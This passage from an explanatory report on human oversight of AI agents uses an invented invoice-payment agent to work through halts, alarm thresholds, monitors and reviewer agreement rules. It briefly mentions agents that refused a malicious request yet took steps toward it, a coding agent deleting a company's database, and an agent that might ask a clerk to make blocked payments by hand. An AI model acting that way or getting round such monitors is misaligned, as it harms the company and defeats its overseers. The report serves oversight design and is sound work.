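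| An engineer blocks the agent's orders in the payment service | None | Nothing |
| The bank suspends the company's access | None | Wages and every other payment |
| Staff cut the power to the payment service | None | Wages, other payments and possibly the latest records |

Revoking the agent's access to the queue stops new orders but not those already waiting. The narrowest halt that stops the loss completely is to block all the agent's orders, waiting and new, in the payment service. To do this, the service must record which orders came from the agent and check the agent's permission again before sending each one. Without that second check, the engineer has to freeze the entire queue, including the wages.

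A still narrower measure would block only payments to accounts that the company has never paid before. That would be enough if the agent were inventing account numbers, but not if it were swapping the details of two existing suppliers. The overseer probably doesn't know yet which fault it is. Using a filter that misses the fault costs €5,000 every five minutes, compared with €500 for blocking all the agent's payments. The overseer should therefore block them all first, and release the safe ones once somebody understands the fault.

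The block has to last longer than the first few minutes. The agent is still adding ten orders a minute, so after an hour 700 would be waiting, and anyone who lifted the block carelessly could release them all. The agent can also send email, and might ask a clerk to make the rejected payments by hand. Once the block is in place, the engineer should revoke the agent's access to the queue and to outgoing email. The agent can then continue reading and sorting invoices, which does no harm.

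The overseer should verify the halt by checking the bank's record of outgoing payments, instead of asking the agent or relying on the payment service's own display. Orders enter the bank's system ten minutes after the agent creates them. If the halt missed the queue, the record would show almost at once that payments were still leaving. A halt that caught the queue but missed new orders would look successful for up to ten minutes, so the overseer has to watch for longer than that before treating the agent as stopped. If the bank's record is unavailable, the overseer can't tell whether the halt worked, and the company should be ready to ask the bank to suspend its access, even though the wages will be late.

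## Setting the evidence that triggers an intervention

An overseer usually has to decide whether to halt a system before knowing whether it is faulty. How much evidence the overseer should require depends on how much harm a missed fault and a needless stop would each cause.

Let p be the probability that the system is faulty, H the further harm it will do if it is faulty and keeps running, and C the cost of halting it. Letting the system run costs p × H on average. Halting it costs C whether or not it is faulty. The overseer should therefore halt the system when

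p × H > C, which is the same as p > C / H

For the invented company's invoice agent, H is €60,000 an hour and C is €6,000 an hour, so the threshold is 6,000/60,000, or 10%. The threshold is the same for a one-minute pause, because both costs grow in proportion to time.

The formula assumes that halting prevents all further harm. If halting stopped only half of the misdirected payments, it would prevent only €30,000 of harm an hour and the threshold would double to 20%. The formula also treats losses as averages, so a company that one bad hour could bankrupt should halt on weaker evidence than the formula requires.

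### What an alarm means

Suppose that the agent is faulty in one hour of every 500. A monitoring program raises an alarm in 90% of the faulty hours and, by mistake, in 1% of the sound ones. Over 50,000 hours, the company can expect this:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty hours | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Sound hours | 499 | 49,401 | 49,900 |
| All hours | 589 | 49,411 | 50,000 |

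Only 90 of the 589 alarms are real, so an alarm means a 15% chance of a fault, even though the monitor catches 90% of faults. Sound hours are so common that even a 1% error rate on them produces most of the alarms. The overseer should still pause the agent after an alarm, because running it for an hour at that risk costs about €9,200 on average, while pausing it for an hour costs €6,000.

The result depends on how often faults occur, which the company may not know, especially for a new agent. If the agent were faulty in only one hour in 1,000, the same alarm would mean an 8% chance of a fault, and pausing would cost more than it saved.

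The same arithmetic applies to any other kind of evidence. If one hour in 500 is faulty, a sign justifies a pause only if it is at least 55 times as likely in a faulty hour as in a sound one. The alarm meets this threshold because it goes off in 90% of faulty hours and 1% of sound ones, which makes it 90 times as likely. Two signs that are each ten times as likely in a faulty hour would together meet this threshold too, since 10 × 10 is 100, but only if they are independent. Two monitors that read the same log may make the same mistake, and so may two people who have talked to each other.

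The overseer should pause the agent before investigating. Suppose a clerk takes 20 minutes to check 20 recent payments. Leaving the agent running during the check costs about €3,100 on average, and pausing it costs €2,000. If the agent is faulty, the clerk has a 64% chance of finding at least one misdirected payment. If all 20 payments are correct, the probability of a fault drops from 15% to 6%, which is below the threshold.

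### Irreversible harm and dangerous halts

Irreversible harm raises H, which lowers the threshold, while danger from the halt itself raises C, which raises the threshold. The company and the variations below are invented.

| Situation | Harm of an hour's fault | Cost of an hour's halt | Threshold | Does the alarm justify a halt? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The invoice agent as described | €60,000 | €6,000 | 10% | Yes |
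| The bank can recover 80% of the misdirected money | €12,000 | €6,000 | 50% | No |
| The fault also sends suppliers' private data to strangers | €240,000 | €6,000 | 2.5% | Yes |
| A halt also delays medicine deliveries to a hospital | €60,000 | €30,000 | 50% | No |

An alarm that doesn't justify a full halt may justify a smaller intervention, because each intervention has its own threshold. If blocking payments to new accounts cost €600 an hour and prevented half of a €60,000 loss, it would make sense at a 2% probability of that loss. Engineers can also lower the threshold for a full halt by making the halt safer. In a chemical plant, for instance, cutting the power may release the heat and pressure that the running process contains, while an orderly shutdown avoids this.

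The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX illustrates a low threshold, which required evidence of danger but not an explanation of it. Aviation authorities grounded the model on preliminary evidence in March 2019, within days of its second fatal crash and, as Perez notes, before anyone had established the cause. China acted first, on 11 March, and the United States was the last of the main regulators to act, on 13 March. The American order let aircraft already in the air fly on to their next planned landing. Grounding was expensive but safe, whereas a third crash would have been irreversible.

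Delaying an irreversible action gives people time to gather evidence. Perez proposes that the law require such a delay for some actions, for example by holding a transfer before settlement or keeping deleted data recoverable. He would make exceptions where the delay is dangerous. The invented company holds payments for ten minutes, so an overseer who receives an alarm just as a fault begins can spend most of that time checking before any money is lost.

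The threshold also depends on whose losses the decision-maker counts. If an insurer refunded two thirds of the misdirected money, the company's own loss would be €20,000 an hour and its own threshold would be 30%. The company would then ignore an alarm that would justify a pause if everyone's losses were counted. Perez objects that AI laws often leave the regulated company to judge whether there is enough evidence to intervene. This matters even if the company is honest, because counting only its own losses can raise its threshold.

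### Kinds of trigger

| Trigger | Example at the invented company | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard limit | More than 4% of the past hour's payments were misdirected | Leaves no room for argument | Misses faults below the limit and may react late |
| Anomaly score | A program rates today's payments as unlike last month's | Can catch faults that nobody foresaw | Also reacts to harmless changes |
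| Staff report | A clerk notices a familiar supplier with an unfamiliar account | Draws on knowledge that the monitor lacks | Depends on somebody looking |
| Outside complaint | A supplier's money has not arrived | Is direct evidence of harm | Arrives after the harm |
| Pattern across steps | The agent edits a supplier's bank details, then pays that supplier early | Can reveal a fault before the harm | Requires a record of the whole sequence |

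A hard limit has two settings, the level and the measurement period. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, describe a Microsoft monitor that reports an incident when more than 4% of a service's calls fail within 60 minutes. They point out that a lower level or a shorter period would make the monitor more sensitive but might produce more false alarms.

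Suppose the invoice agent had the same limit and its monitor could recognise each misdirected payment at once. At 600 payments an hour, the limit allows 24 errors an hour. A faulty agent makes one every two minutes, so the 25th error would set off the alarm after 50 minutes, when the company had lost €50,000. If the monitor measured over ten minutes instead, five errors would set off the alarm, after about ten minutes and a loss of €10,000. But five unrelated mistakes within ten minutes would then also set it off.

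People still notice many faults that monitors miss. Chen and colleagues compared incidents in Microsoft's generative AI services between June 2020 and February 2024 with incidents in its other cloud services. Engineers and customers reported 38.3% of the generative AI incidents, compared with 13.7% of the others. Users often had to report poor answers because a service can return a useless answer without registering an error. Many of the monitors were adapted from tools for other kinds of service, and nearly half of the AI services were still in development or preview, so the gap may have narrowed since.

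Human reports were also more accurate. Among the generative AI incidents, 11.0% of those that monitors raised were false alarms, compared with 6.6% of those that people raised. However, engineers resolved monitor-reported incidents faster, partly because the alerts often linked to a troubleshooting guide.

The 11.0% that Chen and colleagues report is the share of alarms that were false. The comparable figure for the invoice agent is 85%, not 1%, which is the share of sound hours that produce an alarm. Suppliers of monitoring software may call either figure a "false alarm rate", so a deployer should ask which one they mean.

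Outside complaints are hard to weigh because suppliers also complain when the agent is working properly, for instance about invoices the company is disputing. A single complaint may therefore fall well short of the 55-times test. But it identifies a particular payment, which a clerk can look up in a minute. If the money went to an account that doesn't belong to the supplier, the overseer has much better evidence than the alarm provides.

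### Faults that appear only across several steps

An agent might read a confidential file, summarize it and email the summary to someone outside the company. Each step is ordinary office work, but the sequence may leak data. *SafetyDrift* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) presents a monitor for such sequences. The monitor tracks the most sensitive data the agent has read, the most powerful kind of tool it has used, and whether anyone can undo its actions. It then applies twelve rules to these facts to assign one of five risk levels, from "safe" to "violated".

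The monitor then estimates the chance of a violation within the next few steps. To obtain the probabilities, Dhodapkar and Pishori ran an agent based on Claude Sonnet through 40 simulated tasks several times each, 357 runs in all. From 285 of the runs they counted how often the agent moved from each risk level to each other level in a single step. These frequencies form a table, P, which describes a Markov chain, a model in which the next level depends only on the present one. Multiplying the table by itself gives the probabilities over several steps:

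probability of a violation within h steps, starting from level i = the entry for i and "violated" in Pʰ

The probability of a violation differs so much between types of task that the monitor uses a separate table for each type. In research and correspondence tasks, an agent at the second-lowest risk level had an 85% chance of a violation within five steps. In system administration and debugging, the chance was below 5% at every risk level.

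On the remaining 72 runs, the monitor flagged 36 of the 38 violations (94.7%), an average of 3.7 steps in advance. It also flagged 4 of the 34 safe runs (11.8%). A language model that judged each step separately caught 52.6% of the violations and flagged 38.2% of the safe runs. When it also saw the three most recent actions, it caught slightly more violations but raised more false alarms.

The type of task may explain most of the monitor's success. Across the 357 runs, violations occurred in all 100 correspondence runs and 80 of the 100 data-handling runs, but in only 6 of the 157 technical runs. Flagging every correspondence and data-handling run before it started would have caught 97% of the violations and wrongly flagged 12% of the safe runs, which is almost the same as the monitor's results.

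Some of the violations may also have been harmless. The monitor records that the agent sent an email after reading sensitive data, but not what the email contained, so it counts a leak even if the agent removed the sensitive parts.

Violations occurred in more than half of the test runs, but they are probably much rarer in real use. The monitor was eight times as likely to flag a violating run as a safe one, a ratio far below 55. If one run in 500 led to a violation, a flagged run would have only a 1.6% chance of being a violating one. That could justify a quick automatic check or holding one email, but not halting the invoice agent.

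A warning 3.7 steps ahead may also give a person very little time to respond. The coding agent that deleted PocketOS's database took nine seconds, so a monitor for such an agent would have to pause the agent automatically and then alert a person. Dhodapkar and Pishori let the deployer set the threshold and recommend a lower one for a medical agent than for a coding assistant, which agrees with the formula.

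Monitors should also track an agent's actions rather than its words. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) describes agents that explicitly refused a malicious request and later took steps towards carrying it out, such as inspecting files. A trigger based on the written refusal would not have fired.

### Alarm fatigue

People who hear too many alarms begin to respond late or not at all, which is known as alarm fatigue. Process plants have dealt with it for decades, and Human Factors 101's *Alarm management* gives the limits in EEMUA 191, a widely used industry guide. Operators should receive no more than one alarm every ten minutes on average in steady operation, and fewer than ten in the first ten minutes after a major upset. An alarm flood is a rate of alarms that operators cannot manage. IChemE, the Institution of Chemical Engineers, gives the example of more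 than ten alarms in ten minutes, and considers the flood over when the rate drops below five in ten minutes.

At the Longford gas plant in Australia, operators received 300 to 400 alarms a day, or two to three every ten minutes, and routinely ignored them. During one incident they received 8,500 alarms, about 12 a minute. In September 1998 explosions at the plant killed two people, injured eight and cut off Melbourne's gas for two weeks, according to HPOG, an oil and gas industry group.

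The invoice agent's monitor raises an alarm only about once in 85 hours, too rarely to overload the overseer. False alarms may still reduce the overseer's trust, because there is a 44% chance that the first five alarms are all false. An overseer who then concludes that the monitor is broken, or who trusts the agent's output over any warning (automation bias), will ignore the sixth. Each ignored alarm costs the company about €3,200 on average, assuming a fault lasts an hour. The company should therefore tell overseers in advance that most alarms will be false and that pausing is still the right response.

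Counting alarms also understates the work they cause. If one overseer watched 250 such agents, about three alarms would arrive each hour, half the EEMUA limit. But if each took 20 minutes to check, the checks would fill the whole hour, and another alarm would often arrive during a check. HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?*, guidance from Britain's safety regulator, offers a better test. Every alarm should have a defined response, and operators should have enough time to carry it out before conditions get worse. The company also needs an escalation procedure for alarms that nobody answers.

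### The alarms at La Porte

In November 2014, a toxic gas, methyl mercaptan, killed four workers at DuPont's insecticide plant in La Porte, Texas. The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board's *Toxic Chemical Release at the DuPont La Porte Chemical Facility* (2019) attributes the release to flawed engineering design and inadequate safeguards. Misread alarms then delayed the response.

An ice-like solid had blocked a methyl mercaptan pipe, and workers had spent days trying to clear it. Their work let small amounts of gas escape, which set off 32 gas alarms in the 17 hours before the accident. Some staff thought the work on the pipe had caused the alarms. They were also used to the gas's rotten-cabbage smell, which people can detect at one five-thousandth of the legal exposure limit.

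Early on 15 November the blockage cleared, and liquid methyl mercaptan flowed into a vent pipe meant for waste gas. Pressure alarms began at 2:51 am. The operators thought the cause was condensate, mostly water, which they routinely drained from that pipe by hand. Between 3:01 and 3:13 a worker, probably the shift supervisor, opened the drain valves, and methyl mercaptan poured out and killed the supervisor.

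Three gas detectors in the building set off alarms between 3:24 and 3:26. The alarms sounded only in the control room. The operator there acknowledged them while still trying to reduce the pressure, and later did not remember them. When a colleague called for help over the radio, others ran into the building without breathing equipment. The gas had been escaping for about 40 minutes before people in the control room understood the scale of the emergency.

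The 32 gas alarms at La Porte averaged one every half hour, well within the EEMUA limit. The operators' familiar explanations were a greater problem than the number of alarms. The work on the pipe did explain the earlier gas alarms, and condensate had often caused high pressure before. But the same work had opened the liquid's route to the vent pipe. Nobody connected the pressure alarms with that work, and the usual response to high pressure released the gas.

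The invoice agent's overseer could make a similar mistake. Suppose an alarm sounds while the company is moving its suppliers' bank details to a new database. A false alarm is plausible, since many payments will look unusual that week, but the move is also a likely cause of a real fault, because someone may have copied account numbers wrongly. The overseer should pause the agent and have a clerk check 20 payments against the account numbers on the suppliers' original invoices rather than those in the new database, which may contain the same errors as the payments.

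## Deciding how many people must agree

When an alarm sounds, the invented company can let whoever hears it halt the invoice agent, or it can ask several people and count their answers. An agreement rule, written "k of n", means that at least k of the n people asked must favour a stop before it happens. Under 1 of 3, any reviewer can halt the agent, while under 3 of 3, a single reviewer who sees nothing wrong keeps it running. Raising k therefore makes needless stops less likely but missed faults more likely.

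### Two keys and three sensors

The two-person rule for nuclear weapons is the best-known agreement rule. In an American Minuteman missile crew, two officers must each confirm that a launch order is genuine and then turn their keys at the same moment, in slots too far apart for one person to reach both. A crew in another control centre must do the same before the missiles launch. This makes a dangerous action difficult, but refusing is easy because either officer can do it alone. Many banks have a similar rule for opening vaults.

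When a machine is faulty, doing nothing may be more dangerous than acting, so requiring two people to act can make matters worse. Engineers in process plants have long had to weigh the danger of failing to act against that of acting needlessly. A plant's safety system shuts the process down when its sensors detect something like excessive pressure, but a faulty sensor can miss a real emergency or shut down a healthy plant. Kenexis' *Comparison of Voting Arrangements in SIS* (2018), an engineering guide, compares four rules for how many sensors must detect a problem before the plant shuts down.

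| Sensors that must agree | Chance of no shutdown in a real emergency | Needless shutdowns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 3.3% | Taken as the baseline |
| 1 of 2 | 0.14% | Twice the baseline |
| 2 of 2 | 6.6% | About 1/1,550 of the baseline |
| 2 of 3 | 0.43% | About 1/520 of the baseline |

Adding a second sensor reduces one kind of failure and doubles the other. Adding a third and requiring two of the three to agree reduces both, because the other two outvote a sensor that fails either way. But this is the most expensive and complex of the four arrangements, and Kenexis recommends a single sensor wherever that meets the plant's targets.

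### Three reviewers and one alarm

People misjudge far more often than sensors fail. Suppose the finance director, the duty engineer and the payments clerk review each alarm without conferring. Each recognises a real fault 80% of the time and wrongly reports one 10% of the time. If p is the chance that one reviewer votes to stop, the chance that at least two of the three do is

3p²(1 − p) + p³

The first term covers the three ways in which exactly two people can vote to stop, and the second covers a unanimous vote. Setting p to 0.8 gives the share of faults caught, 89.6%, and setting it to 0.1 gives the share of false alarms that lead to a stop, 2.8%. The formula for 1 of 3 is 1 − (1 − p)³, and for 3 of 3 it is p³.

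To compare the rules in money, the company needs to know how likely a fault is once the alarm has sounded. The earlier alarm calculation puts this at 15.3%. Suppose that a missed fault runs for eight hours, until someone reads the evening log, and loses €480,000. Then

average cost per alarm = 0.153 × share of faults missed × €480,000 + 0.847 × share of false alarms that lead to a stop × cost of a needless stop

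| Rule | Faults caught | False alarms that lead to a stop | Average cost if a needless stop costs €6,000 | Average cost if it costs €600,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 3 | 99.2% | 27.1% | €2,000 | €138,300 |
| 2 of 3 | 89.6% | 2.8% | €7,800 | €21,900 |
| 3 of 3 | 51.2% | 0.1% | €35,800 | €36,300 |
| One reviewer alone | 80% | 10% | €15,200 | €65,500 |
| Stop at every alarm, without review | 100% | 100% | €5,100 | €508,200 |

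If a needless stop costs €6,000, letting any one of three reviewers halt the agent is clearly the cheapest rule. Requiring a majority costs more than halting the agent at every alarm without asking anyone, because the vote prevents some needless stops but lets a few very expensive mistakes through.

If a needless stop costs €600,000, for instance because it makes the company miss the deadline on a large contract, 2 of 3 becomes the cheapest rule. With these error rates, 1 of 3 is the cheapest of the three rules when a needless stop costs less than about €34,000, 2 of 3 is cheapest from there to about €1.2 million, and 3 of 3 is cheapest above that.

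Majority voting also depends on each reviewer being right more often than wrong. If a subtle fault reduced each reviewer's chance of recognising it to 40%, a 2 of 3 vote would catch only 35.2% of such faults, fewer than the 40% a single reviewer would catch. With a 1 of 3 rule, the company would still catch 78.4%.

### The cost of waiting for replies

These figures assume that everyone answers immediately. If the company instead messages all three reviewers together, each might take ten minutes to reply on average. If the response times are exponential, a reviewer who hasn't replied is equally likely to do so in any given minute, however long the wait has been. The first reply then arrives after an average of 10/3 = 3.3 minutes, because any of the three can send it. The second takes another 10/2 = 5 minutes, and the last another 10. The average waits are therefore 3.3 minutes for one reply,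 8.3 for two and 18.3 for all three.

If the agent is faulty and still running, those waits cost €3,300, €8,300 and €18,300. Disagreement lengthens them, because a reviewer who misses the fault doesn't count towards the number needed to stop the agent. For faults the reviewers catch, the average wait is 4.6 minutes when a stop needs 1 of 3 reviewers and 11.2 minutes when it needs 2 of 3.

The ten-minute hold on payments helps if the alarm sounds just as the fault begins. There is a 95% chance that at least one reviewer replies within ten minutes, a 69% chance that at least two do, and a 25% chance that all three do.

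The company can avoid most of this loss by pausing the agent as soon as the alarm sounds and then asking the reviewers whether to keep it paused. Pausing is the cheaper choice anyway, and it also limits the damage if the reviewers reply very late.

An exponential distribution favours the strict rules because it assumes that everyone eventually replies. If the finance director is on a plane, the system cannot be stopped under 3 of 3. Under 2 of 3, the engineer and the clerk must both recognise the fault, so the share of faults caught drops from 89.6% to 64%. The company's escalation procedure should include a default for when someone does not reply.

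### When reviewers make the same mistake

Almost all the gains from a second and third reviewer depend on the reviewers judging independently. If the clerk and the engineer wait to hear the finance director's opinion and then agree with it, all three votes reflect the director's judgment alone. Whichever rule the company has chosen, it then catches 80% of faults and halts the agent in 10% of false alarms, at an average cost of €15,200 an alarm. That is nearly eight times the cost of the 1 of 3 rule with independent reviewers.

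If the other two copy the director in even half of all cases, the share of faults missed under the 1-of-3 rule rises from 0.8% to 10.4%.

Reviewers who never speak to one another can still make the same mistake if they rely on the same information. Suppose 10% of faults leave no trace in the payment records, and all three reviewers consult only those records. Adding more reviewers who do the same cannot raise the share of faults caught above 90%. Adding one reviewer who calls suppliers may help more than adding five who check only the payment records.

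Engineers allow for this with a "beta factor", the share of failures that affect all of the redundant devices at once. Ye (2020), in *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae*, shows that when two or more devices must agree, the rate of needless shutdowns is roughly

β × the rate for a single device

because independent devices so rarely fail together. The figures from Kenexis match Ye's formulas with β set to zero. If β were 5%, needless shutdowns under 2 of 3 would be about 27 times as frequent as Kenexis calculates, and the chance that a 1 of 2 arrangement fails in an emergency would roughly double. Both arrangements would still be much better than a single sensor. For people, β is probably well above 5%, since colleagues share training, records and a boss.

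### What double-checking achieves in hospitals

For decades, many hospitals have required two nurses to check a medicine before giving it, with disappointing results. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2020), a systematic review, found 13 studies, three of them of good quality. One of those three linked double-checking to fewer errors, another found no link, and the third measured only how often nurses followed the rule. None of the 13 examined whether patients came to less harm. An older comparison, cited in *Oncology nurses’ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications*, found 2.12 errors per 1,000 medicines with double-checking and 2.98 with single-checking. The researchers who made it doubted that such a small difference mattered clinically.

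One likely reason is that the second check is rarely independent. At a children's hospital in Sydney in 2016, policy barred nurses from sharing details of the medicine before or during the check. Observers watched nurses give 3,563 doses that required a double-check, and the nurses checked only 36 (1%) independently. For 3,296 doses (92.5%), one nurse told the other something that could influence the answer, such as the name of the drug. Errors, including minor departures from procedure, were about as common with a double-check (72 per 100 doses) as without one (71 per 100).

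Where the policy let nurses choose whether to ask for a second check, they made 29 errors per 100 doses when they asked and 37 when they didn't. Nurses may ask when they feel unsure, which is when a colleague's attention is most useful. They may also have been more careful in other ways when they asked, so the check may not explain the whole difference. The hospital did too few independent checks to measure their effect, so these results don't show that such checks fail.

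Experiments give more encouraging results. In *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check*, Douglass, Elder and Watson (2018) planted errors in a simulated emergency. Single checkers caught a dosing error 9% of the time, and pairs caught it 33% of the time. For a wrong vial, the figures were 54% and 100%. If two people each caught 9% of dosing errors independently, a pair would catch about 17%, so the pairs did better than independence predicts. Talking may have helped them, but only 21 pairs double-checked, and seven caught the dosing error.

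The instructions may matter as much as the number of checkers. ECRI's *Independent double checks worth the effort if used judiciously and properly* describes a simulation in which a second nurse looked for medicines meant for another patient. The nurses detected 15% of these errors with an ordinary checklist and 80% with one that prompted them to verify the patient's identity. Without such direction, people may skip most of the check. In another simulation, *Opioid Room of Horrors*, participants completed a median of one of the seven items in a double-check.

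*Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 14 studies of the practice, ten of which examined why nurses skip the check or do it less thoroughly. The causes included interruptions, heavy workloads, crowded medicine rooms and the lack of a second nurse. Each checker may also rely on the other to be careful, and junior nurses may hesitate to question a senior colleague's work. Zhao and colleagues recommend requiring double-checks only in higher-risk situations and providing enough staff to do them. In Sydney, each check took the second nurse 6.4 minutes on average, excluding the time spent finding them.

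The company in the example can easily apply these findings. Each reviewer should receive the alarm separately and record a verdict before seeing anyone else's, especially the finance director's. Each should also have something specific to check. The clerk might compare 20 account numbers with the suppliers' original invoices, while the engineer looks for recent changes to the software and the director asks the bank about rejected payments.

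### One person to stop, several to restart

A common arrangement lets one person stop a system but requires several to restart it. This follows from the agreement rule, because if any k of n people can halt a system, keeping it running takes at least n − k + 1 people who don't want to halt it. Ye uses the same conversion for safety devices. At the invented company, any one of three people may stop the agent, so all three must accept its running. If one person could then restart it alone, two colleagues who disagreed could keep switching it on and off, and the outcome would depend on who acted last.

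Stopping an agent should also require fewer people than restarting it because the delay in finding a second person is ten times as harmful while a faulty agent is running as it is during a pause. By the time anyone considers a restart, after an alarm and a stop under the 1 of 3 rule, which lets any one of three reviewers stop the agent, the probability of a fault has risen from 15.3% to about 40%. Suppose the three reviewers now examine fresh evidence, again independently and with the same error rates.

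| Approvals needed to restart | Faulty agent restarted | Sound agent left halted | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 3 | 48.8% | 0.1% | €93,200 |
| 2 of 3 | 10.4% | 2.8% | €20,000 |
| 3 of 3 | 0.8% | 27.1% | €2,500 |

This table is based on assumed costs of another €480,000 if a faulty agent restarts and €6,000 for a wrong refusal. Requiring all three people to agree is by far the cheapest rule if all three are available. If one of them is often away, the company could name deputies or accept two approvals based on different evidence.

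The arrangement works badly where stopping is dangerous or very expensive, as in the €600,000 example. In that case, the company might require two people for a full stop but let anyone order a smaller intervention alone, such as holding payments to new accounts.

A 1-of-3 rule can also produce too many stops. Under it, 60% of the stops that follow an alarm are needless. Ye warns that frequent needless shutdowns make operators lose trust in a safety system and bypass it, temporarily or for good. Each shutdown also requires people to investigate and restart the process, which gives them more chances to make a mistake. A demanding restart rule adds to this burden, and a clerk who knows that three managers must sign before payments resume may wait and see instead of stopping them.

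When everyone has the power to stop a system, each person may also leave it to the others, as the riders at Davis station may have done. Suppose each of the three reviewers is 80% likely to act on a fault when alone, but only 40% likely when two others share the responsibility. The chance that at least one acts is 78.4%, slightly lower than with a single reviewer. Naming one person who must answer each alarm, while still letting the other two act, would avoid this.

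Finally, one person can abuse the power to stop a system. Perez points out that anyone near an escalator can press its stop button without cause. At the invented company, an obstinate reviewer could halt the agent again after every restart. The company could let one person stop the agent on new evidence but require a second person's agreement to stop it again on evidence the group has already considered.

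### Voting, discussion and veto

When reviewers disagree, an organisation can count votes, have them discuss the case until they agree, or let one person decide. Voting keeps their judgments independent but ignores the strength of each person's evidence. A clerk who has just spoken to a supplier whose money never arrived gets the same vote as an engineer who glanced at a dashboard. Discussion lets the clerk explain, but it also lets a confident colleague talk the clerk out of a correct warning.

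Breast screening provides large-scale evidence on both methods. Readers examine X-rays and decide whether to recall a woman for further tests, so a missed cancer is comparable to a missed fault and a needless recall to a needless stop. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* covers 99,013 screens that two radiologists read without seeing each other's answers. Adding the second reader and recalling a woman if either radiologist flagged her, a 1 of 2 rule, raised cancers found from 616 to 698 and needless recalls from 2,312 to 2,842.

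If the second reader had made mistakes as often as the first but independently, the number of needless recalls would have risen by more than 2,200. The actual increase was much smaller, which suggests that both readers misread the same images.

Consensus meetings can remove many of the false alarms that a 1 of n rule creates. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues, 2026) describes a German study of 15,356 women that added an AI program to the usual two radiologists. Any of the three could send a case to a meeting, where the two radiologists and a programme director decided whether to recall the woman.

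| Readers | Cases sent to the meeting | Women recalled | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 1,403 | 689 | 105 |
| Two radiologists and the AI program | 2,264 | 838 | 115 |

The program added 861 cases to the meetings. After discussion these led to 149 more recalls and ten more cancers found.

The study also suggests that adding a different kind of reviewer helps more than adding another of the same kind. An average radiologist found 76.5% of the 115 cancers. If two such radiologists' misses were independent, the pair would miss 5.5% of the cancers, but actual pairs missed 8.7%. A radiologist paired with the program missed 3.5%, close to the 2.7% expected if their misses were independent. The 115 include only cancers that at least one reader flagged, so the true overlap between readers' misses is larger. The program missed 13 of the cancers, including four of an aggressive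 type called triple-negative.

Lehnen and colleagues counted a case as free of cancer if the meeting dismissed it, so we cannot tell from their figures whether any of the dismissed warnings were correct. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, could check this because they had 39 months of follow-up records. They took the original first reader's decisions on 45,602 British women, replaced the second reader with an AI program, and had pairs of readers discuss the disputed cases until they agreed. At one of the two screening centres, the pairs also reviewed cases that both the first reader and the program had flagged.

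| | Before discussion, if either flag leads to a recall | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all 723 cancers flagged | 65.4% | 49.2% |
| Share of cancers that appeared between screenings flagged | 32.4% | 8.8% |
| Women without cancer recalled | 11.8% | 3.2% |

By discussing cases, the pairs spared nearly 3,900 women a needless recall, but they also dismissed correct warnings about some 117 women who had cancer or developed it during the follow-up. The program had flagged 93 of these women. The pairs often had good reason to doubt it. In 36 of the 84 cases where experts had recorded the cancer's location, the program had failed to mark the right place. But in another 24, the pairs overruled the program even though it had marked only the cancer.

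After discussion, a reader paired with the program found about as many cancers as two human readers did (49.2% against 48.0%), so most of the program's advantage in finding cancers early had disappeared. Warren and colleagues suggest that a better program, able to explain its flags, might preserve more of that advantage. Readers also spent more time on disagreements. At one centre, the number of cases needing discussion rose from 891 to 2,158, although the estimated total reading time still fell by 36%.

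In this study, discussion had much the same effect as raising k, with fewer needless recalls and more missed cancers. That trade-off may be reasonable in screening, where most women are healthy and a recall causes worry and further tests. It would be a poor one for the invented company when deciding whether to pause its agent, because a missed fault is so much worse than a needless stop.

A veto can override the agreement rule without anyone noticing. Suppose any of the three reviewers may stop the agent, but one of them, the finance director, may overrule the other two. The agent then stops only when the director sees a fault, so the other two have no effect and the company catches 80% of faults instead of 99.2%. If two of the three must agree and the director has the same veto, it catches 76.8%. A veto over restarting is less harmful, because using it wrongly only prolongs a pause.

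The three methods work best in sequence. The first warning pauses the agent, each reviewer records a verdict separately, and they discuss the case only if they disagree. With these error rates, they disagree after about 30% of alarms. Lehnen and colleagues used a similar order, in which radiologists could not see the program's result until the meeting. The agent should stay paused during the discussion so that nobody gains by wearing the others down.

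### The two-person check on biometric matches

Article 14(5) of the EU's AI Act, in the European Commission's consolidated text, covers systems that identify people remotely, for example by comparing faces on camera with a database. The organisation using such a system may not act on a match until at least two people have "separately verified and confirmed" it. Each must have the necessary competence, training and authority.

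The rule applies to acting on the system's output, so one verifier can block action by declining to confirm a match. Like the missile crew's keys, it makes the dangerous action harder to take than to refuse. That suits a case in which a wrong match may get an innocent person detained or turned away. But verifiers may also block correct matches. If each verifier recognises 80% of them, two independent verifiers will both confirm only 64%.

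The Act lifts the two-person requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, but only where EU or national law deems it disproportionate. A false match in these areas can deprive someone of their liberty or their right to stay in a country. If governments use the exception widely, the rule will mainly protect people in places such as shops and stadiums.

It is less clear whether the two verifiers must be independent. "Separately" implies two checks, but the article doesn't explicitly require the second person to be unaware of the first one's answer. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 73*, a law firm's copy of the Act's explanatory text, both may work for the same organisation, and one may be the person operating the system. Under the recital, the requirement should not cause unnecessary burden or delay, and it could be enough for the system's logs to record the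 two verifications automatically. Recitals are not binding, but courts use them to interpret the articles.

On that reading, an operator could confirm a match, tell a junior colleague that it looks right, and have the colleague click "confirm" a few seconds later. The log would show two verifications. If each person wrongly confirms one false match in ten, two independent verifiers would let through one in a hundred, but this pair would still let through one in ten. The Sydney nurses fell into the same habit even though their policy expressly prohibited it, and the Act's wording is weaker than that policy's. A deployer that wants the full benefit of a second verifier should hide the first verifier's answer from the second and give both verifiers the original images without the system's confidence score.

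## Writing the escalation procedure

Whoever writes an escalation procedure has to answer seven questions in advance:

1. Who receives the alert?
2. What may each person do alone?
3. When does the case move up to someone with more authority or knowledge?
4. How long does each person have to decide?
5. What happens if nobody decides in time?
6. Whom can staff call at other organisations?
7. What must they record, and where?

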